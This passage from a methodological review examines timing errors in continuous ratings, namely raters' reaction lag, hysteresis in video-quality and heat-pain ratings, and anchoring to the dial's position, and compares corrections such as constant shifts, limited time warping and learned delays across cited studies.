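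Individual lags varied widely around the averages, from 0.84 to 9.92 seconds. For one event, five raters adjusted arousal within 1.24 to 2 seconds and the sixth did nothing, while for another event the valence lags ranged from 1.4 to 9.92 seconds. One rater took between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds to adjust valence after four of the events and almost ten after the fifth. On average, lags varied more between events for the same rater (a standard deviation of 1.73 seconds for arousal and 1.93 for valence) than between raters for the same event (1.30 and 1.58). This suggests that giving each rater a fixed delay would not be enough, although the sample was only five events and six raters, and timing reactions by eye adds some error. The researchers also chose the clearest events they could find, and reactions to subtle ones probably take longer.

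Most other estimates come from finding the time shift that best aligns a trace with something in the recording, such as the speaker's face or voice. Mariooryad and Busso did this with faces in an earlier paper, *Analysis and Compensation of the Reaction Lag of Evaluators* (2013), and Khorram and colleagues did it with speech in recordings of French and German conversations.

| Source | What people rated | How the researchers found the lag | Arousal | Valence |
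|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mariooryad and Busso | five clear events in conversations | timed each reaction by eye | 3.18 s | 3.45 s |
| Mariooryad and Busso | 44 conversations from the same collection | best match with the speaker's face | 2.3 to 3.9 s | 3.4 to 3.7 s |
| Khorram and colleagues | French and German conversations | best predictions from speech | 2.4 s | 2 s |

Estimates of the lag for emotion in conversation range from two to four seconds, but they differ on whether arousal or valence takes longer. Valence was slower than arousal in the timings by eye and faster in the French and German recordings. Another team, cited by Khorram and colleagues, found a lag of four seconds for arousal and two for valence. Any difference between arousal and valence seems to be smaller than the difference between sets of recordings.

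The evidence for music is thinner. In *Enhancing Empathic Accuracy*, Nghiem, Kouros and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the traces of 123 people who had listened to nine solo piano pieces and rated the emotion in them. The musicians had rated the same pieces. The researchers allowed for timing errors of up to eight seconds, as they did for video, but did not measure the listeners' lag directly. Moving each listener's trace earlier by its best constant delay tended to make it match the musicians' ratings less closely than no correction did. Listeners may often have been on time because they could partly anticipate where a musical phrase was going. Nghiem and colleagues cite experiments in which people predicted other people's emotions a step or two ahead, and listeners might do the same with a familiar style of music. Alternatively, the delay may have varied too much for any constant to fit.

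### Moving the whole trace earlier

The simplest correction moves the whole trace earlier by a constant amount. That amount is hard to choose because there is no record of the true emotion to align the trace with.

In their earlier paper, Mariooryad and Busso used the speaker's face as a stand-in. Software measured 20 facial movements, such as a raised brow, and three angles of the head in each frame of video. A clustering program then sorted the frames into a small number of typical faces. The researchers averaged the raters' traces, slid the average earlier by $\tau$ seconds, took its mean over each sentence, and sorted the sentences into two, three or four classes. Finally they calculated the mutual information between the type of face and the class of rating:

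$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is how often face type $x$ and rating class $y$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs overall. If the face gives no information about the rating, every fraction equals 1 and the sum is zero. The sum grows as certain faces go more reliably with certain ratings. Correlation would have been simpler, but it measures straight-line relations, and there's no reason to expect a frown twice as strong to mean a rating twice as low.

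They repeated the calculation for every $\tau$ from 0 to 10 seconds in steps of 40 milliseconds. The mutual information rose, levelled off, and then slowly fell. They took the point where it stopped rising as the lag, which favours short delays over long ones that fit about equally well. The estimates were between two and five seconds, depending on the quality and the number of classes.

The researchers trained classifiers to predict the class of rating from the face, with and without the shift. Some form of shift (a constant one, two or three seconds, or the estimated lag) gave higher accuracy in 33 of 36 comparisons, and the estimated lag did best on average. In the later paper, which used both faces and speech, the gain averaged more than 7% of the uncorrected accuracy. This is a modest improvement that would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 54%. The researchers chose each lag without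 using the speaker they tested it on, which rules out the most obvious kind of circularity. But they shifted the ratings in both the training and test data, so the gain reflects a better fit between ratings and faces. If a rater reacted mainly to the words, aligning the ratings with the face would not improve them and could make them worse.

Khorram and colleagues also tried constant shifts, from 0 to 6 seconds in steps of 0.4, and trained a small network on speech for each. Predictions of arousal improved until the shift reached 2.4 seconds. Predictions of valence improved up to 2 seconds and then stayed level until 3.2, so there was no single best value. This search takes a lot of compute because each candidate delay needs its own network.

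A face or voice isn't always available for estimating the lag, and a single shift for everyone ignores the difference between slow and fast raters. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues measured each rater's delay separately. Their raters marked laughter in clips about seven seconds long. Six of the clips were the same for everyone, and the researchers had marked the exact start and end of the laugh in each beforehand. They used each rater's average delay on those six to correct that rater's other clips. The method is simple and needs no model, and raters do the same task on the calibration clips as on the others. The researchers give no score for the uncorrected labels, though, so it isn't clear how much the correction helped. They also read Mariooryad and Busso's results as showing that a constant shift usually does as well as the more elaborate estimate.

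Shifting a rating trace by a constant amount fully corrects for lag only when the lag is constant. Suppose a viewer's experience sits at 5 and rises to 8 twice, for two seconds each time. If the ratings always lag by exactly two seconds, shifting them two seconds earlier aligns them with the experience. If the viewer instead reacts to the first event after one second and to the second after three, perhaps because the first is a laugh and the second a sarcastic remark, no single shift aligns both.

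| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trace with a constant lag | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Trace with a varying lag | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The recorded trace with the constant lag is wrong in eight of the twelve seconds, and its correlation with the experience is −.5. Moving it two seconds earlier makes every remaining rating right and raises the correlation to 1, so the rater's only error was in timing.

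Before any shift, the trace with the varying lag is wrong for six seconds and has a correlation of −.13. Moving it one second earlier aligns the first peak with its event but leaves the second two seconds late. Moving it three seconds earlier aligns the second peak but puts the first two seconds before its event. Moving it earlier by the average lag, two seconds, gets half of each peak right. Each of these shifts leaves four seconds wrong, and no shift gives a correlation above .21. Given how much the lags of Mariooryad and Busso's raters varied from event to event, real traces probably look more like this one.

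### Stretching and squeezing the trace

If the delay changes along the way, the correction has to change too. Dynamic time warping does this by stretching some parts of the trace and squeezing others until its peaks and dips line up with those of a reference. The program compares every moment $i$ of the reference $x$ with every moment $j$ of the trace $y$, and looks for the cheapest way to pair them off from beginning to end without ever going backwards in time. The cost of the best pairing up to any point is the mismatch at that point plus the cheapest way of getting there:

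$$D(i,j) = |x_i - y_j| + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

In the example above, the program would pair seconds 4 and 5 of the trace with seconds 3 and 4 of the experience, and seconds 11 and 12 with seconds 8 and 9. This compresses the five quiet seconds in between into three and puts both peaks in the right place. But the program must also pair the ends of the two records, and the trace stops while the dial is still at 8, so the last three seconds of the experience come out as 8 instead of 5. If both records had run a second longer, with the dial back at 5, the repair would have been perfect.

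The program would make the same correction if the viewer had slept through the second event and knocked the dial at second 11. It aligns similar shapes and cannot distinguish a late reaction from an accidental movement with the right shape. Nghiem and colleagues found a real example in a study where people watched videos of someone describing an emotional experience and rated how that person had felt. The speaker's own rating was the reference. One viewer's trace peaked at about 40 seconds, and unconstrained warping matched that peak with a small bump in the speaker's ratings at about 65 seconds, which was probably noise. The match would mean that the viewer anticipated the change by about 25 seconds.

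So Nghiem and colleagues put a limit on the warp. If $\gamma(t)$ is the moment in the trace that gets paired with moment $t$ in the reference, they require that

$$|\gamma(t) - t| \le \nu \quad \text{for every } t$$

and set $\nu$ to 6, 8 or 10 seconds, going by published estimates of how late raters can be. A mismatch of a few seconds counts as bad timing, and the method corrects it. A larger one counts as disagreement and stays in. Their method also compares the slopes of the two traces, using the square root of the slope with its sign kept, so that it pairs rises with rises and falls with falls even when the two people use different parts of the scale.

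They tested it on 500 simulated raters, so they knew what each trace would have looked like with perfect timing. The table gives the average distance between the corrected trace and the perfectly timed one, so lower is better. The columns differ in how well the simulated raters understood the speaker. The raters' perfectly timed traces correlated with the speaker's at about .81, .62 and .25.

| Correction | Good raters (.81) | Middling raters (.62) | Poor raters (.25) |
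|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.57 | 5.33 | 7.82 |
| Best constant shift for each rater | 4.39 | 6.72 | 11.35 |
| Warping without a limit | 3.75 | 8.13 | 14.25 |
| Warping by up to 8 seconds | 3.33 | 5.10 | 7.80 |

Limited warping gave the best results in every comparison, but it improved on no correction by 7% for the good raters, 4% for the middling ones and almost nothing for the poor ones. The other two corrections, unlimited warping and a constant shift, were worse than no correction. Unlimited warping did worst with the raters who understood least, because their ratings contained the most disagreement that the program could wrongly treat as lag. For the good raters, it overestimated the correlation with the speaker by about .08, while the constant shift underestimated it by .05.

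The simulations may have been unfair to the constant shift. Their timing errors were random stretches and squeezes, without the usual lag that makes a whole trace two or three seconds late. Real traces are nearly always late, and a constant shift is a reasonable first correction for that. The simulations do show that it can make a trace worse when the errors are irregular. The limit also matters. In another run with the limit fixed at 8 seconds, the method worked well when the true largest error was within about two seconds of that figure, so researchers need to know roughly how late people are before starting.

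No perfectly timed trace exists for the 121 real viewers, so Nghiem and colleagues could only compare the corrections with each other. Unlimited warping raised many viewers' correlation with the speaker to nearly 1, which is hard to believe for a video whose speaker showed little emotion. Limited warping gave correlations between those and the uncorrected ones. The choice of correction also changed the findings. Without any correction, viewers who tended to feel positive emotions were slightly better at following the mildly positive video, with a slope of 0.012 and a standard error of 0.005. The slope fell to 0.005 and was no longer significant after the constant shift, but it was 0.013 after limited warping. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and suggest letting some people pause the video while they rate, which would remove the time pressure and show more directly how much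 of the mismatch was due only to timing.

Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* that disagreement between raters is often information about how ambiguous the emotion was, and that researchers lose it when they treat the disagreement as noise. Warping one trace onto another also discards this information, which is another reason to be cautious about warping.

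Measuring response lag requires a reference to compare the ratings with. A speaker's rating of their own feelings can serve as one, though it also lags if the speaker made it while watching the video. When people rate their own feelings about a film, there is no such reference, so researchers often warp the raters' traces in time to align them with each other. This removes the differences between slow and fast raters and sharpens the combined trace, but it leaves any delay that all the raters share. Mariooryad and Busso make this point about earlier alignment work, some of which corrected only the delays between raters. Removing the shared delay requires something outside the ratings, such as a face, a voice or a calibration clip. Warping also needs the finished trace, so it suits recordings better than an agent that learns while someone is rating it.

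### Learning a delay that varies

Raters react faster to some kinds of event than to others, and a program can learn these differences. Khorram and colleagues built a network that predicts ratings from speech and learns the delays in the same training. At each moment, it makes a set of predictions of the emotion from the sound and gives each one a weight that depends on the sound at that point. Each prediction in the set has its own single delay, and the network shifts both the prediction and its weight later by that amount. It then compares the weighted average of the shifted predictions with the raters' trace. If raters react quickly to laughter, for example, the network can learn to give the most weight during laughter to a prediction with a short delay.

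This kind of training adjusts each number in the network in the direction that reduces the error, which only works if the error changes gradually as the delay changes. A pure shift in time doesn't allow this, so each shift also blurs the signal slightly. The blur loses little information because people's ratings change slowly. When the researchers removed every change faster than one cycle every two seconds from the raters' traces, the traces hardly altered.

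The delays started at random values between 0 and 20 seconds. With only one delay to learn, the network settled between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds in 45% to 80% of training runs, depending on the recordings and the quality being rated. That range matches the constant shifts found by searching. In the other runs, the network got stuck on a worse value. Delays that started out negative, as if raters reacted before the event, tended to become positive during training. For good predictions, the network needed at least 8 delays for arousal and 16 for valence.

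The researchers scored the predictions by the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$C = \frac{2\,r\,s_a s_b}{s_a^2 + s_b^2 + (m_a - m_b)^2}$$

in which $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the raters' trace $a$ and the network's prediction $b$, while $m$ and $s$ stand for the mean and standard deviation of each. It reaches 1 only if the two match in level and spread as well as in shape, which ordinary correlation ignores. The comparison was with the team's own earlier network, which had no explicit delays.

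| Recordings | Quality | Earlier network | Network with learned delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | arousal | .794 | .814 |
| French | valence | .419 | .475 |
| German | arousal | .374 | .433 |
| German | valence | .336 | .432 |

Three of the four gains were statistically significant, and the one for arousal in the German recordings was not. The earlier network is a demanding comparison because it looks at a long stretch of speech at once and can absorb some of the delay. The scores therefore don't show how much the correction adds to an uncorrected trace. Explicit delays did allow a much smaller network, with 57,000 parameters instead of 1,415,000 for valence in the German recordings.

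This network learned to copy the raters' traces, so its final output lags as much as the raters did. A corrected signal would have to come from the predictions inside the network, before it applies the delays. These predictions estimate what a rater with no lag would have reported, and their accuracy depends on how much of the emotion was audible. For valence, even the best score in the table is below .5, so using them would replace a late trace with a rather inaccurate one.

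### Beginnings and endings

At the start of a recording, the dial is where the researcher set it, and for the first few seconds the trace shows only that setting, not a reaction. The music psychologist Emery Schubert found that ratings at the start of a piece are unreliable while listeners are still orienting themselves. In addition to the usual delay, they have to work out what kind of piece it is and what would count as a 7 on the scale. Listeners can otherwise be consistent. Fayn and colleagues point out that Schubert got very consistent ratings when the same people, most of them musically experienced, heard Romantic orchestral music again, though other researchers have found less consistency with pop and metal. One remedy is to cut the opening, as Liebenthal and colleagues did with their film clips.

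If the computer stops recording when the film ends, the rater's reaction to the last three seconds isn't recorded, and shifting the trace earlier doesn't recover it. Khorram and colleagues describe one team that applied a constant shift and had to discard the first few ratings and, to match, the last few seconds of the recording. In the worked example above, the last two seconds of experience have no rating.

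Response lag matters most to researchers who use the final rating as a measurement. After a longer film, Fayn and colleagues asked people how confusing it had been overall, and the answers correlated with the last value on the throttle (the rank correlation was .45 for people rating one quality and .68 for people rating two, with about 20 people in each group). With a normal lag, that last value is a reaction to a moment a few seconds before the end. Leaving the dial running for a few seconds after the film would capture the reaction to its final moments, but it would also capture whatever people feel about the film being over.

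## Different ratings on the way up and on the way down (hysteresis)

Hysteresis means that people rate the same stimulus level differently when the stimulus is rising than when it is falling. It is easiest to see on a graph of rating against stimulus level, where the ratings on the way up and on the way down form two lines that enclose a loop.

A delay alone also produces a loop when ratings are plotted against the stimulus. Suppose a stimulus rises steadily from 0 to 10 and falls back to 0 while two people rate it with a dial. The late rater reports every level correctly, but two seconds after it occurs. The reluctant rater has no delay, but moves the dial only enough to keep the error within one point. The table gives their ratings at three levels, on the way up and on the way down.

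| Stimulus level | Late rater, stimulus moving 1 point a second | Late rater, stimulus moving 0.1 points a second | Reluctant rater, either speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 up, 6 down | 3.8 up, 4.2 down | 3 up, 5 down |
| 5 | 3 up, 7 down | 4.8 up, 5.2 down | 4 up, 6 down |
| 6 | 4 up, 8 down | 5.8 up, 6.2 down | 5 up, 7 down |

At the faster speed, the late rater has the bigger loop, with a gap of 4 points against 2. When the stimulus slows down tenfold, the late rater's gap shrinks to 0.4, and the reluctant rater's gap stays at 2. For a lag of $k$ seconds and a stimulus that moves $r$ points a second,

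$$\text{gap} = 2rk$$

Researchers can tell lag from true hysteresis by repeating the same rise and fall more slowly. If the gap between ratings on the way up and on the way down shrinks in proportion to the speed, it comes from lag. Any gap that remains at very slow speeds is true hysteresis. With a lag of four seconds and a stimulus that moves one point a minute, lag accounts for a gap of only 0.13 points.

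How slow the test must be depends on how long the past keeps its influence. If that influence fades gradually, the formula still holds for a steady rise and fall, with the time constant of the fading in place of $k$. A time constant of 70 seconds would leave a gap of 2.3 points at one point a minute, and a researcher who tested no slower than that would mistake the gap for true hysteresis. Slower tests have a drawback with painful heat, because people's pain changes over time even at a constant temperature.

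The direction of the loop also helps show whether lag is the cause. Lag makes ratings too low on the way up and too high on the way down. If ratings are lower on the way down than on the way up, lag can't be the reason.

### Video quality: quick to punish, slow to forgive

Engineers who study compressed or damaged video have a standard procedure for continuous rating called single-stimulus continuous quality evaluation. Viewers see only one version of the video (hence "single-stimulus"), without the undamaged original beside it, and keep moving a slider to show how good the picture looks.

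*Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality* (Seshadrinathan and Bovik, 2011) used a similar procedure with 38 viewers. The researchers made 150 damaged versions of ten short clips by compressing them or simulating transmission errors. Viewers moved a mouse along an on-screen bar from "Bad" to "Excellent" during each clip, then gave the whole clip a single rating on a new bar. The cursor started at the centre and viewers took about a second to respond, so the researchers dropped the first second of every trace.

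Viewers lowered their ratings sharply when the picture got worse, but raised them much less sharply when it recovered. Seshadrinathan and Bovik attribute this effect, which they call hysteresis, to viewers' memory of the poor picture. For two example clips, they compare the viewers' average rating over time with scores from a program that estimates quality. In one clip, both drop together, but the program's scores recover quickly and the viewers' ratings do not. The program may have overestimated how much the picture had improved, which would weaken the comparison.

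Their model turns a program's quality scores $g(t)$ into something closer to what viewers report. It has a memory part, the worst score of the previous $\tau$ seconds:

$$x(t) = \min_{t-\tau \,\le\, s \,<\, t} g(s)$$

The paper prints this formula with $x$ on the right as well, which would fix the memory at its first value for the whole clip. The accompanying text describes the minimum of the quality scores, and so does *HVS Revisited* (2022), a later quality model with the same component. The other part, $y(t)$, covers the present and the next $\tau$ seconds. The program sorts those scores from worst to best, $v_1$ to $v_K$, and averages them with weights $w_k$ that fall off along half a bell curve, so that about 95% of the weight goes to the worst third:

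$$y(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k$$

The adjusted score is a mixture of the two, and the average of the adjusted scores is the prediction for the whole clip:

$$g'(t) = \alpha\, y(t) + (1-\alpha)\, x(t)$$

Seshadrinathan and Bovik set $\tau$ to 2 seconds and $\alpha$ to 0.8. They tested the model on five existing quality measures by checking how closely each measure's ranking of the clips matched the ranking from viewers' final ratings.

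| Measure of quality | Rank correlation, plain average over time | Rank correlation, hysteresis model |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (pixel errors) | .606 | .626 |
| SSIM (local structure) | .697 | .733 |
| Spatial MOVIE | .727 | .801 |
| Temporal MOVIE (motion) | .806 | .815 |
| MOVIE (both parts) | .789 | .839 |

Every measure improved by .01 to .07. The settings seem to have been chosen on the same clips, but the results hardly changed as $\tau$ varied from one to three seconds.

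The improvement is weaker evidence for slow forgiveness than it looks. Suppose a ten-second clip has a quality of 8 throughout, except for a 4 in the fifth second, and $y$ is simply the lowest of the present score and the next two. The model gives 4.8 for seconds three to five, 7.2 for seconds six and seven, and 8 for the rest. The average drops from 7.6 to 6.88, mostly because $y$ gives extra weight to bad moments. The memory lowers the score by only 0.8 points, for two seconds. Seshadrinathan and Bovik report similar results for any $\alpha$ above 0.5, and at $\alpha = 1$ the model would have no memory. So the table mainly supports the idea that bad moments count for more in a final rating. The model also lowers the score two seconds before the picture gets worse. A viewer couldn't do this, but it does no harm when predicting a final rating.

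By the speed test, this memory is closer to lag than to true hysteresis. If the quality drifts slowly, the worst score of the last two seconds is almost the same as the current one, and the loop closes. Ratings recover more slowly than they drop, so a constant time shift can't correct both, but they would catch up after a few seconds of steady quality.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment* (2020) distinguishes hysteresis from the recency effect, the extra influence of the most recent material on an overall judgement. In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder had people rate a three-minute video continuously and also give overall ratings for segments of 10 to 180 seconds. Their model of the overall ratings gives less weight to older moments. In Seshadrinathan and Bovik's clips of about ten seconds, extra weight on the later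 part made the predictions worse, and the plain average of the trace correlated at .96 with the final rating. The hysteresis they describe is in the trace itself, so it matters more for estimating what viewers thought at a given second. In *Modeling the Time-Varying Subjective Quality of HTTP Video Streams With Rate Adaptations* (2014), Chen, Choi and colleagues tried to predict these moment-to-moment judgements for internet video, whose picture quality changes with the connection, and named hysteresis as one of the main difficulties.

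### Pain: more relief than the temperature explains

With painful heat, the loop can run the other way. Pain can fall by an unexpectedly large amount after a small fall in temperature, an effect pain researchers call offset analgesia. In the usual experiment, the heat rises by a degree and then returns to where it was. *No temporal contrast enhancement of simple decreases in noxious heat* (Beck, Gnanasampanthan and colleagues, 2019) describes the first systematic study of the effect, in which a drop of 1°C brought as much relief as a drop of 15°C.

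Alter, Aung and colleagues (2020), in *Onset hyperalgesia and offset analgesia*, tested both directions in 74 healthy people, who rated their pain continuously on a 100-millimetre slider. They first found the temperature, 45.8°C on average, at which each person rated a steady 30-second stimulus on the forearm at about 50. They then alternated between that temperature and one a degree higher, and compared the ratings in the last 20 seconds with ratings of constant heat at the same final temperature.

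| Pattern | First 5 seconds | Next 5 seconds | Last 20 seconds | Pain compared with constant heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | lower temperature | higher | lower | less |
| Step down | higher temperature | higher | lower | less |
| Inverted | higher temperature | lower | higher | more |

In the inverted pattern, the rating peaked 13.2 millimetres above the rating for constant heat (confidence interval 9.3 to 17). Alter and colleagues call this increase onset hyperalgesia. It was about as large as offset analgesia after they adjusted for how pain changes under constant heat. The 13.2 is probably somewhat too high, because they measured the difference when the inverted trace was at its maximum, and chance fluctuations help create a maximum. The comparison over the whole 20 seconds doesn't have this problem, and it also showed a difference.

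In onset hyperalgesia and offset analgesia, the same temperature gets a higher rating after a rise and a lower one after a fall, the opposite of what lag does. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Alter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put offset analgesia at only 4.6 millimetres. *Offset analgesia and onset hyperalgesia with different stimulus ranges* tested 21 people and found both effects with 2°C steps but neither with 1°C steps.

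The loop's direction also depends on the experiment. In one design, researchers give a series of heat stimuli that get hotter until the person's rating reaches a set level, then cooler until the rating falls back to it, and repeat the cycle. Ratings were higher than predicted in the cooling series and lower than predicted in the heating series. Lag would produce a loop in this direction, but so could people sticking close to their previous answer.

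Cecchi, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Predictive Dynamics of Human Pain Perception*, describe how pain follows temperature with an equation of motion. In simplified notation, with $P$ for pain, $T$ for temperature and dots for rates of change, it is

$$\ddot{P} = f(T) - c\,\dot{P} + b\,(\dot{T} - h)\,P$$

The first term raises pain once the temperature passes a threshold, and the second damps changes in pain. The third raises pain when the temperature rises faster than $h$ and otherwise lowers it, more strongly the faster the temperature is dropping. The third term also grows with the pain itself, so pain falls faster than it rises.

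The equation fitted people's continuous ratings with an average correlation above .9. Simpler models, in which pain just followed the temperature, did worse even after a penalty for the equation's extra parameters. The equation was less accurate at predicting ratings of new patterns. When the researchers fitted it to a simple on-off pattern and then predicted ratings of a more complicated one, the correlation was .68, compared with .93 when they fitted it to the complicated pattern directly.

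For very slow heating, both rates of change in the equation can be set to zero, and the predicted pain settles at $P = f(T)/(bh)$. This depends only on the present temperature, so the loop closes, with the same predicted pain at a given temperature on the way up and on the way down. In this model, as in the video model, the effect comes from recent change, not from a permanent difference between the two directions. The model's good fit to faster patterns does not show whether people's ratings behave this way under very slow heating.

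### Pleasure that outlasts its cause

Past experience seems to affect pleasure ratings for longer. In *Beauty at a glance* (Brielmann, Vale and Pelli, 2017), 21 people looked at a picture or sucked a sweet for between 1 and 30 seconds. They rated their pleasure during that time and for another minute by spreading two fingers on a tablet, wider for more pleasure. On average, ratings rose with a time constant of about 2.5 seconds and stayed level until the picture or sweet was gone. They then decayed with a time constant of about 70 seconds, so more than a third of the extra pleasure remained when the recording stopped.

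People rated the blank screen higher after the picture went away than before it appeared. This difference isn't permanent, since the ratings were falling, but it lasts far longer than any response lag. The 70-second figure is rough because it is longer than the minute of recording that followed each stimulus, and because fits to different groupings of the data gave 60 and 80 seconds, with 136 for single trials.

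Slow fingers are an unlikely explanation. In a pilot test, three people used the same finger-spread method to track random numbers from 1 to 9 that changed every three seconds, with a typical error of 1.5 points on the 10-point scale. Participants also rinsed their mouths after the sweet, which limits lingering taste. Participants may really have kept enjoying the picture in memory. Pleasure ratings for one-second pictures peaked after the picture had gone. But participants were told to rate their pleasure from the picture or sweet for the whole trial, so some may have been reporting how much they had liked it rather than how they felt at that moment.

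### In the feeling or in the report

If someone in Alter's experiment feels less pain after the temperature drops, a correction that closed the hysteresis loop would remove real relief from the ratings. If the person feels the same pain as under constant heat but overreacts to the change when moving the slider, the loop is a rating error.

Collecting ratings in a second way can rule out the device as the cause of a large drop. In *Investigating endogenous pain modulation through pupillometry* (Leonhartsberger, Iwanojko and colleagues, 2026), 29 people said a number from 0 to 10 at a tone every five seconds. Their average rating fell from 7.9 to 3.9 when the heat went from 48°C back to 47°C, so a large drop does not require a slider. People may still overreact to a change when choosing a number to say aloud. The study also had no comparison with constant heat, so some of the drop might have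 happened without the temperature change.

Giving people an empty scale for each rating reduces hysteresis further, because they don't have to adjust an existing answer. Beck and colleagues applied heat for 6 seconds and sounded a tone one second before the end. Once the heat had stopped, an empty scale appeared and participants rated the pain they had felt at the tone. They rated 46°C about the same whether it had been 46°C all along or had just dropped from 47°C.

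The researchers also ran a test without a rating scale. Each participant felt two stimuli and said which one had contained a drop in temperature, and the researchers made the drop smaller until people began to get it wrong. If drops felt unusually large, small ones should have been easy to notice. Starting from 45°C, people needed a drop of 3.01°C but a rise of only 1.64°C. When the drops started from 47°C, so that both tests covered similar temperatures, the thresholds were 1.72°C for drops and 1.26°C for rises, with no reliable difference. An earlier experiment by Mørch, Frahm and colleagues, in *Distinct temporal filtering mechanisms are engaged during dynamic increases and decreases*, used ratings and found an enhanced response to drops.

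The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to conclude that offset analgesia is an artefact of continuous rating. Beck's participants had one to five seconds of heat before the drop, compared with ten in Alter's experiment, and the tone sounded less than two seconds after the drop, perhaps before much relief had developed. Beck and colleagues suggest that the effect needs either a rise beforehand or longer heating. Alter's step-down pattern produced extra relief without a rise between painful temperatures, which favours longer heating. To settle this, researchers would have to give everyone ten seconds of heat before the drop, and have half of them rate continuously and half rate a single moment, several seconds after the drop, on an empty scale.

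Studies of the nervous system provide better evidence that some of the relief is real. In earlier experiments that Alter and colleagues cite, the brief rise and fall in temperature reduced pain even when it happened on the other arm, so the skin under the heater can't be the whole explanation. *Distinct brain mechanisms support spatial vs temporal filtering* found that during offset analgesia, activity was lower in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and pain, and higher in the brain stem. *Evidence for a spinal involvement in temporal pain contrast enhancement* argues that the spinal cord contributes too, which would mean the signal changes before the person chooses a rating.

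Pupil size is easier to record but less informative. Leonhartsberger and colleagues found that pupils shrank by 20% after the drop in temperature, from 3.95 to 3.16 millimetres. That was about their size before the heat began, although people still rated their pain at 3.9. The drop in people's pain ratings was not significantly correlated with the change in their pupil size (r = −.32). Pupils also respond to surprise and alertness, so they may have shrunk only because the heat had become less alarming.

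## Anchoring to the previous dial position

For each rating, a rater using a dial decides only whether to move it from its current position and how far. This anchoring can produce hysteresis loops, and it also distorts ratings of a stimulus that never reverses direction.

### Why the dial tends to stay where it is

*The Ordinal Annotation Game* (Pinitas, 2026) describes rating as a game in which raters gain when their answer matches the one they expect most other people to give, but every change they make takes effort. If a small correction isn't worth the effort, the rater leaves the dial alone. Pinitas offers this as a way of thinking about raters and doesn't estimate how much effort a change takes. It probably takes little with a dial under the thumb and more when the rater has to look away from the film to find a mouse pointer.

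Ignoring small changes can also make a change in rating appear in the wrong scene. Suppose a viewer's interest in a film falls by one point on a 100-point scale every ten seconds, and the viewer moves the dial only when it is eight points off. The trace stays flat for 80 seconds and then drops eight points at once, probably when something on screen reminds the viewer of the dial. Anyone reading the trace would attribute the whole drop to that scene, even though interest had been falling for more than a minute.

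The current position also gives the rater a reference point, since it is easier to judge something "a bit worse than this" than to rate it "54". Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021), in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, relate such judgements to adaptation level theory, which the psychologist Helson developed from the 1940s. In this theory, people experience a stimulus as a departure from a default level, which is a weighted average of past stimuli. The last rating on a dial provides such a default.

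The ends of the scale can turn these relative judgements into errors that last after the extreme moment has passed. Suppose a viewer would rate three scenes 90, 110 and 90 if the scale went past 100. The dial goes to 90 and then stops at 100. If the viewer then feels a fall of 20 and turns the dial down by 20, the third scene gets 80, although it was as good as the first.

### Where the dial starts

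The dial starts where the researcher put it, usually at the centre. How long this starting position affects the ratings depends on how anchoring works. In the weighted average from the first section, with a weight of 0.5 on the previous rating, a starting error of 20 points shrinks to less than one point after five ratings. If the rater instead ignores any gap of under five points, a starting error of four points remains for as long as the experience holds steady. Researchers commonly cut the opening seconds from a trace, which removes the error that fades but not the one that persists.

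The centre of the scale is also not neutral for everyone. Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, had Norwegian adults rate their mood on a phone slider four times a day for 30 days, then asked them which position meant "neutral". On a scale from 0 to 100, 82% chose a point within five of the middle, and on a scale from −50 to 50, 89% did. Among the others, those with higher average ratings over the month tended to place neutral higher (the correlations were .71 and .73). A person who is usually fairly happy may call 65 neutral, so a dial that starts at 50 would indicate a mildly bad mood for them.

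In another part of their study, Cloos and colleagues showed people a line with no marker on it, because earlier work suggested that starting a slider in the middle may make answers cluster. People who feel close to neutral might leave the marker where it is, while those who move it might move it well away from the middle. A line can start without a marker when people give a single answer, but a dial always has a position.

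Researchers could test this directly by starting each rater's dial at 30, 50 or 70 at random and measuring how long the three groups' traces stay apart. They seem to have hardly ever done this with continuous ratings, so the size and duration of the effect are mostly guesswork.

### Tracking a plain colour

Feelings have no true value to check a trace against, so Booth, Mundnich and Narayanan (2018), in *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations*, had raters track a colour instead. Ten people (nine, according to a later paper from the same group) watched a plain green screen and moved a slider between 0 and 1 to match the intensity of the green as it changed. The researchers made the videos, so they knew the correct setting throughout. One video lasted 267 seconds and included stretches of constant colour. The other lasted 178 seconds, and its colour changed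 throughout.

The raters made two systematic errors. They pushed the slider too far when the green grew stronger or weaker, and they moved it while the colour was constant. Booth and Narayanan suggest that the movements during constant colour were corrections by raters who had noticed that the slider didn't match what they saw. If so, the second error may often follow from the first. A rater overshoots during a fast change, notices the mismatch once the colour settles, and moves the slider back. The trace then rises and partly falls even though the screen only got greener.

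Overshooting may reflect what the rater sees rather than a clumsy movement. If a green looks stronger just after a darker one, both the overshoot and the later correction are accurate ratings of how it looks at the time. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers knew the intensity on the screen but not how it looked to each person.

*Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (Mundnich, Booth and colleagues, 2019) lists further faults in the same traces. Reaction times varied, biases appeared and disappeared, and raters disagreed about how green a given number should be.

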